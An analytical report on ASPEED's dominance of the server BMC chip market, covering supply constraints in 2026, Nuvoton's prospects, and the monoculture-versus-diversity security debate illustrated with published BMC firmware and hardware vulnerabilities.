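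Server makers can afford to stockpile BMCs because the chips are cheap. A shortage that outlasts the stockpile is harder to handle, because a board designed for an AST2600 won't accept a Nuvoton chip. An approved second board design would help, but the maker has to finish it before the shortage begins.

Buying from both ASPEED and Nuvoton protects a server maker if ASPEED makes a mistake or favours other customers. It offers less protection against an earthquake or a blockade that stops chip production in Taiwan, because Nuvoton is also Taiwanese and may depend on some of the same factories.

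### Tight supply in 2026

ASPEED had more orders than it could fill in mid-2026. Lin said on 3 June that the main constraint was supply chain capacity (Chen, 2026, *Aspeed sees 2027 demand surge as agentic AI tightens supply chain capacity*). Customers were already placing large orders for 2027 to secure supply.

By September, Lin said, bottlenecks were easing and orders for 2027 already exceeded the company's expected revenue for all of 2026, which had never happened before (Han, 2026, *AI demand gives Aspeed visibility into 2027 as supply constraints ease*). Lin also announced a fourth-quarter price rise to reflect higher costs (卓, 2026, *信驊董座林鴻明：Q4反映成本進行調漲！明年訂單超過今年營收*).

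ASPEED's third-quarter results fit Lin's description. Revenue was NT$4.79 billion, above the company's forecast of NT$4.1 billion to NT$4.3 billion, according to *信驊一天跌掉1,235元 基本面亮眼卻遇高檔賣壓* (蘇, 2026). Investors expected NT$6.6 billion to NT$6.8 billion in the fourth quarter. If they are right, revenue for 2026 will be roughly NT$18 billion, about twice that of 2025. Orders for 2027 exceed that amount.

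These orders are an imprecise forecast of how many BMCs customers will use, because buyers who fear a shortage order early and may order more than they need. Stolarski and colleagues see signs of this across the server industry, where buyers are stockpiling components. Higher prices also raise the value of ASPEED's orders without increasing the number of chips ordered.

In September, ASPEED signed a contract with the packaging and testing company ASE for capacity from 2027 to the end of 2028, according to 三立新聞網's *信驊敲定「神教」長約 鎖定AI晶片產能至2028年底！本土法人報告曝* (2026). It wanted to avoid having orders but no chips to ship. The AST2700 was a growing part of shipments, according to the same report, so ASPEED's newest BMC had reached customers by then.

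On 2 December, DIGITIMES's *BMC需求勁揚 信驊卡位封測產能、提前備料* (2026) reported that ASPEED was securing more packaging and testing capacity and buying materials early. ASPEED was also expanding its arrangements with suppliers to include joint work on technology as well as booked capacity. The bottlenecks may have eased since June, but ASPEED evidently doesn't expect much spare capacity.

Such contracts can strengthen ASPEED's position. A large company with two years of orders can promise a packaging company steady work, while a smaller rival may have to wait for the remaining capacity. The contracts protect ASPEED's customers only from competition for capacity, not from a fire or power failure that stops the packaging plant.

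### Nuvoton's forecast for 2027

Nuvoton's sales in 2027 will be a good test of whether the BMC market is becoming less concentrated. Liu (2026) reported in November, in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*, that the company expected its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026. Existing customers were ordering more, and new ones, including cloud companies and start-ups, were about to begin mass production.

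The forecast compares Nuvoton's growth with its own growth a year earlier. Nuvoton gains market share only if it grows faster than the market, and ASPEED's revenue rose 88 percent in the first ten months of 2026. Both companies could grow strongly while their market shares hardly changed.

Suppose that ASPEED has 70 percent of the market, Nuvoton 20 percent and one other company 10 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 4,900 + 400 + 100, or 5,400. Suppose that in 2027 Nuvoton doubles its sales, ASPEED's sales grow by half and the third company's stay the same. ASPEED's share falls to about 68 percent and Nuvoton's rises to about 26 percent. The index falls only to about 5,300, so Nuvoton would need several such years to change the market much.

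Outsiders may find it hard to measure market share even for a single year. DIGITIMES's *新唐看好2027年BMC出貨續增 揭量子技術與智慧眼鏡布局* (2026) reported that Nuvoton's AI and computing category fell to 31 percent of its business in the second quarter because a memory shortage hurt PC sales, even though cloud companies' demand for BMCs kept rising. The category seems to combine PC chips and BMCs, so growth in one can hide a decline in the other. Shipment counts would show each company's share of BMCs, but neither ASPEED nor Nuvoton appears to publish them.

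Nuvoton's best opportunity is probably in racks that cloud companies design around their own AI chips. IDC found that revenue from servers with accelerators other than GPUs more than tripled in a year, to $27.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The designers of these racks can choose a BMC before they have any boards or firmware to convert. In May 2026, DIGITIMES linked growing demand for Nuvoton's BMCs to AI racks with as many as 120 BMCs each. ASPEED has the advantage in NVIDIA's racks, which already use the AST2600.

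## Does one dominant supplier make servers less secure?

ASPEED's large market share makes it more likely that a single flaw will expose most of the world's servers at once, but it does not necessarily raise the average number of servers exposed. Security researchers argued over this difference in the 2000s, when Microsoft Windows was dominant, and much of their reasoning also applies to BMC chips.

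### The case against a dominant supplier

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned about monoculture, a population of computers so alike that they share the same flaws. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next machine was largely predictable. Spare computers protect an owner against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that also works on the spares. The researchers therefore recommended using more than one kind of system. The trade association that published the paper had warned about Microsoft during the US antitrust case, but it said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

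The bridge flaw fits this argument well. One chip design left routes open in servers from IBM, Quanta, Gigabyte and Supermicro, and in NetApp's storage systems. A buyer who split an order between Gigabyte and Supermicro would have had the same flaw in both brands. Attackers also save effort, because a program that uses the AST2500's bridges on one company's board needs little change to work on another's. If the boards used three unrelated chips, attackers would have to study each one.

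A dominant supplier is also an attractive target for sabotage. Someone who secretly altered ASPEED's designs, or interfered with their production at TSMC, could affect the customers of most server brands.

The comparison with Windows worms has limits. The bridge flaw can't spread by itself, because an attacker needs root on each host. Geer and colleagues were most worried about home users, and thought specialists could protect the most important systems. Servers have professional administrators, but many rarely update BMC firmware.

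### The case for uniformity

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop on the risks. Its report, by Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three classes:

| Class of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform systems |
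|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Settings chosen by an administrator or user | Helps the defender, because experts can prepare one secure configuration |
| Technology | Programming or design errors | Helps the attacker, because every system has the same error |
| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Helps the defender, because a mixed group gives intruders more ways in |

The report advised the Air Force to go ahead. Participants believed configuration attacks were the most common but had no data to confirm it.

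Much of the bridge flaw resembles a configuration problem, since the graphics device's P2A bridge is unsafely enabled by default and firmware can switch it off. Uniformity should help with such a problem, and it did within OpenBMC, where Weiss's 2022 patch closed the routes on every board that used the common set-up code. But AMI, Supermicro and Vertiv had separate firmware, and QCT's customers waited 39 months for a repair. ASPEED's customers had the same chip without the same configuration, so they all got the flaw but had to arrange many of the repairs separately, which is worse than the position the workshop recommended.

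Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defended uniform software if it came with automated diversity, which randomly changes the internal layout of each copy of a program so an attack written for one copy will probably crash another. A chip maker can't easily do the same with the buses in a finished chip. According to the workshop report, automated diversity also does not stop attacks that exploit what an interface is designed to do, and an AHB bridge is designed to pass on reads and writes. BMC firmware could still randomise where its programs sit in memory, but an intruder could search the memory for them through an open bridge, as Eclypsium's researchers did on QCT's server.

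Identical systems can also help defenders. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that copies of the same program watch for attacks and alert the rest. BMC owners benefit more simply, because when someone finds an open route on one AST2500 board, everyone with that chip knows what to test, and culvert can test boards from many makers.

In *Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, found three faults in its argument. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their updates, settings and networks. The Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. Second, running two systems costs more and requires more expertise. Third, two or three suppliers provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties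 grown in South America, and a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

Bradner (2004) made a similar objection. If an organisation used operating systems from ten suppliers that shared no code, a flaw in one would put only about 10 percent of its machines at risk. But Bradner doubted that anyone could find more than three suppliers. BMC buyers face the same shortage of suppliers.

### What three suppliers would change

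To see what a buyer gains and loses by diversifying, suppose that each chip design has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw and that flaws in different designs are independent. With one supplier, there is a 10 percent chance that every server is exposed.

With three suppliers of equal size, all the servers are exposed only if all three designs are flawed. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The chance that all three designs are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. That leaves a 27.1 percent chance that at least a third of the servers are exposed.

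| Share of servers exposed | Chance with one supplier | Chance with three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72.9% |
| One third | 0% | 24.3% |
| Two thirds | 0% | 2.7% |
| All | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected share exposed | 10% | 10% |

The expected share of exposed servers is the same in both cases, so the better choice depends on how much harm an operator would suffer at different levels of exposure. A cloud company that can keep its service running while a third of its servers are shut down for repair would get into serious trouble only if at least two thirds were exposed. The chance of that is 2.8 percent with three suppliers and 10 percent with one, so this company should prefer three.

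A company that stores the same secret on every server, such as a key for signing software, should prefer one supplier. An intruder needs only one exposed server to steal the key, and the chance that some servers are exposed rises from 10 percent with one supplier to 27.1 percent with three. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the key on fewer machines, which may be easier than changing its BMCs.

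If an operator's losses rise in proportion to the number of exposed servers, its risk is the same with one supplier as with several. Such an operator should choose a single supplier, because a second and third would add to its costs.

An operator gets the benefit of diversity only if it buys from all three suppliers. If three suppliers divide the market but each operator uses only one, each operator still has a 10 percent chance of complete exposure. The public benefits because a country's hospitals or banks are less likely to all be exposed at once, but individual buyers have little reason to pay for that. Geer and colleagues saw a role for governments in such cases and argued that competition policy had become part of security policy.

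### Where the model breaks down

The benefit of using several suppliers depends heavily on the assumption that flaws are independent. Suppose the three chips run the same firmware, which has a separate 5 percent chance of a flaw that exposes every server. The chance of complete exposure is then about 5.1 percent with three chip suppliers and 14.5 percent with one. Using three suppliers makes complete exposure about three times less likely, compared with a hundred times in the original model.

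Chips from different suppliers can also share a factory, a processor design or a block of security circuits. If ASPEED's rivals adopted the Caliptra security block, for example, a mistake in its published design could affect several brands of BMC. Publishing the design might make such a mistake less likely, but the chips would no longer fail independently.

The 10 percent chance may also vary with a supplier's size. A large supplier can spread the cost of testing over more chips, and more outside engineers work with its products. If this halved the chance of a flaw to 5 percent, the expected share of exposed servers would also halve, but the chance that every server is exposed would still be 50 times as high as with three suppliers at 10 percent each. ASPEED's record only modestly supports the idea that larger suppliers make safer chips. The company closed the known bridges in the AST2600's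 silicon, but only in revision A3, after the disclosure.

One supplier can also sell more than one design. An operator with both AST2500 and AST2600 servers already has some diversity, though the two chips are similar enough that a flaw in one is a good reason to check the other. A flaw in a chip does not expose every server that contains it, because some firmware blocks the attack route. The model is most useful for comparing the two arrangements, and its percentages are not estimates for real chips.

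### Flaws in other companies' controllers

Switching to another company's controller would not have guaranteed safety, because controllers from Nuvoton, Dell and HPE have all had flaws in how they start.

Nuvoton's flaw was in the BootBlock, an early boot program for its NPCM7xx chips. According to the CVE record, CVE-2024-38433 (2024), the BootBlock reads a header that describes the U-Boot image on the flash chip. Someone who could already write to the flash could alter this header and possibly run their own code. Ferdinand Nölscher of Google found the flaw, and Nuvoton fixed it in version 10.10.19.

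The flaw also affected Dell's iDRAC9 controllers. Dell's *DSA-2024-223* (2024) lists the Nuvoton BootBlock as a third-party component and names more than 100 affected products across the 14th to 16th generations of PowerEdge servers. Dell said that other protections in iDRAC limited the exposure to people with physical access to the server. A customer who had chosen Dell to avoid ASPEED would still have relied on a widely shared chip.

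Earlier, in September 2018, a researcher showed that someone could replace the controller's firmware on Dell's 12th- and 13th-generation PowerEdge servers. ServeTheHome's *iDRACula Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Legacy Dell EMC Servers* reports that Dell confirmed the method within 16 hours and regarded it as a new way to reach a known vulnerability. The 14th generation was safe from this method because Dell had added a hardware root of trust, but that did not help the millions of older servers in use. Their owners were in much the same position as owners of the AST2500, where only a new chip can change the power-on defaults. Six years later, the BootBlock flaw affected the 14th generation as well.

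HPE's iLO 5 controller has what the company calls a silicon root of trust. *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) describes a start-up chain with five stages, from code fixed in the chip to the programs that administrators use. Airbus Seclab's *ilo4_toolbox* documents a logic error near the end of this chain, in the kernel's check of those programs. The researchers used the error to install firmware in which they had changed only the greeting on the remote login service. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions before 1.37 as affected in *CVE-2018-7113* (2018). Because the flaw was in software, HPE could fix it with an update, without changing the chip.

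All these attacks require an intruder to first find a way to write to the flash or install an update, whereas an open bridge on an AST2500 lets someone with root on the host write to the flash directly. By this measure, ASPEED's flaw was worse. A list of published BMC research in Moore's slides has 12 entries from 2013 to 2019, and only one is about ASPEED's bridges. The others include work on controllers from HPE, Dell and Supermicro. But researchers choose what to study, so the list can't show which company's chips have the most flaws.

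Dell's response to the BootBlock flaw also shows an advantage of having one company control the firmware. Dell published its advisory, with repaired firmware for all three generations, 17 days before the public record of the flaw appeared. ASPEED could not release a repair in this way for the bridge flaw because its customers controlled the firmware. A dominant chip is less dangerous if one organisation can repair most of the servers that contain it.

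### Shared firmware

AMI's firmware is a second point of concentration. According to SecurityWeek, it runs on millions of devices from at least 11 companies, including Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and NVIDIA. The list doesn't identify the chips, so it does not show how much of this firmware runs on BMCs from ASPEED's rivals. If a rival's BMC also runs AMI's firmware, switching to it from an ASPEED chip would not remove the firmware's flaws.

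One such flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker log in to a BMC over the network without a valid password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirmed it in firmware for servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. The HPE model, the Cray XD670, used AMI's firmware, although most HPE servers use iLO. Eclypsium found the flaw while checking AMI's fix for a similar flaw from 2023, and could not tell whether that fix was incomplete or a later change had introduced the new flaw.

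This AMI flaw is closer than the bridge flaw to what Geer and colleagues feared, because an attacker can use it against many BMCs over a network without first controlling their hosts. Attackers have used it, and Moore identified it as the first BMC entry in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Fixes are slow to reach servers because, as Eclypsium notes, owners have to wait for other suppliers to add AMI's fix to their own products.

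The workshop report warned that a successful standard is itself a kind of monoculture, and IPMI is a good example. Its login procedure gives a password hash to anyone who asks about a valid account. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* reports that about two thirds of the controllers on the public internet (24,650 of 36,872) did this. The fault is in the specification, so any controller that follows it correctly has the fault, whatever chip it contains.

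Even separately written versions of IPMI can have serious flaws at the same time. In August 2026, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* listed eight affected products, including OpenBMC, HPE's iLO, Dell's iDRAC and AMI's firmware. A buyer who had mixed several of these products could still have had to repair every server.

Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes a flaw in host start-up firmware that most server makers use. The flaw does not involve the BMC, but it would limit what an operator could gain from using a mix of BMC chips.

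An operator that wants real diversity should therefore compare the firmware, standards and update arrangements of its servers as well as their chips. Two ASPEED servers with separately written firmware may share fewer firmware flaws, but more silicon flaws, than an ASPEED server and a Nuvoton server that both run AMI's firmware.

### When one company makes the BMC and its guard

If a board's BMC and its AST1060 protection chip both come from ASPEED, whether the AST1060 provides an independent check depends on the threat.

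The AST1060 is a largely independent defense against an intruder who has taken over the BMC's software, because it runs its own firmware. A bug in OpenBMC does not introduce the same bug into the AST1060.

The check is less independent if the problem originates within ASPEED. The same engineers might misunderstand a bus in the same way, reuse a faulty circuit in both chips or write unclear instructions for both. An attacker who broke into the company's design systems might be able to alter both products. There is no public evidence of a flaw common to the two chips, but no published test has looked for one.

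Suppose a BMC has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw and its guard has a 10 percent chance of failing to contain it. If the two are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. If they come from the same company and a flaw in the BMC raises the guard's chance of failing to 50 percent, both fail 5 percent of the time. That is five times the risk with an independent guard, but half the risk with no guard. An ASPEED guard is therefore worth having, but one from another supplier, such as Lattice, should protect better against ASPEED's own mistakes.

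If a board runs AMI's firmware on its ASPEED BMC and AMI's Tektagon on the AST1060 that guards it, ASPEED supplies both chips and AMI supplies the firmware for both. Running OpenPRoT on the AST1060 instead could reduce the dependence on AMI without a change of chip.

HPE's arrangement is more concentrated still, because iLO's root of trust is in the management chip itself. Black Hat's summary of the talk *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (Gazet et al., 2021) calls that chip "both your first and last line of defense" for customers who, unlike Google with its Titan module, can't design their own security hardware.

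### Flaws and alleged implants

Unlike the flaws described so far, an implant requires sabotage. It is a part or circuit that someone secretly adds to hardware to spy on or control it.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had placed tiny spy chips on Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

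The evidence for the bridge flaw is different because anyone with an affected server can run culvert to see whether the routes are open. The bridges are unlikely to be a deliberate backdoor, since ASPEED described them to its customers and helped make Linux work without one of them. iLOBleed was malicious, but it was altered firmware and needed no extra hardware.

The risk of an implant like the one Bloomberg described depends on who assembles the board, so using a different BMC supplier would not prevent it. A hidden change to ASPEED's own chip design could reach most server brands at once because of ASPEED's market share. Buyers would struggle to detect it, since they can't see the full circuit design. No public evidence suggests that anyone has made such a change.
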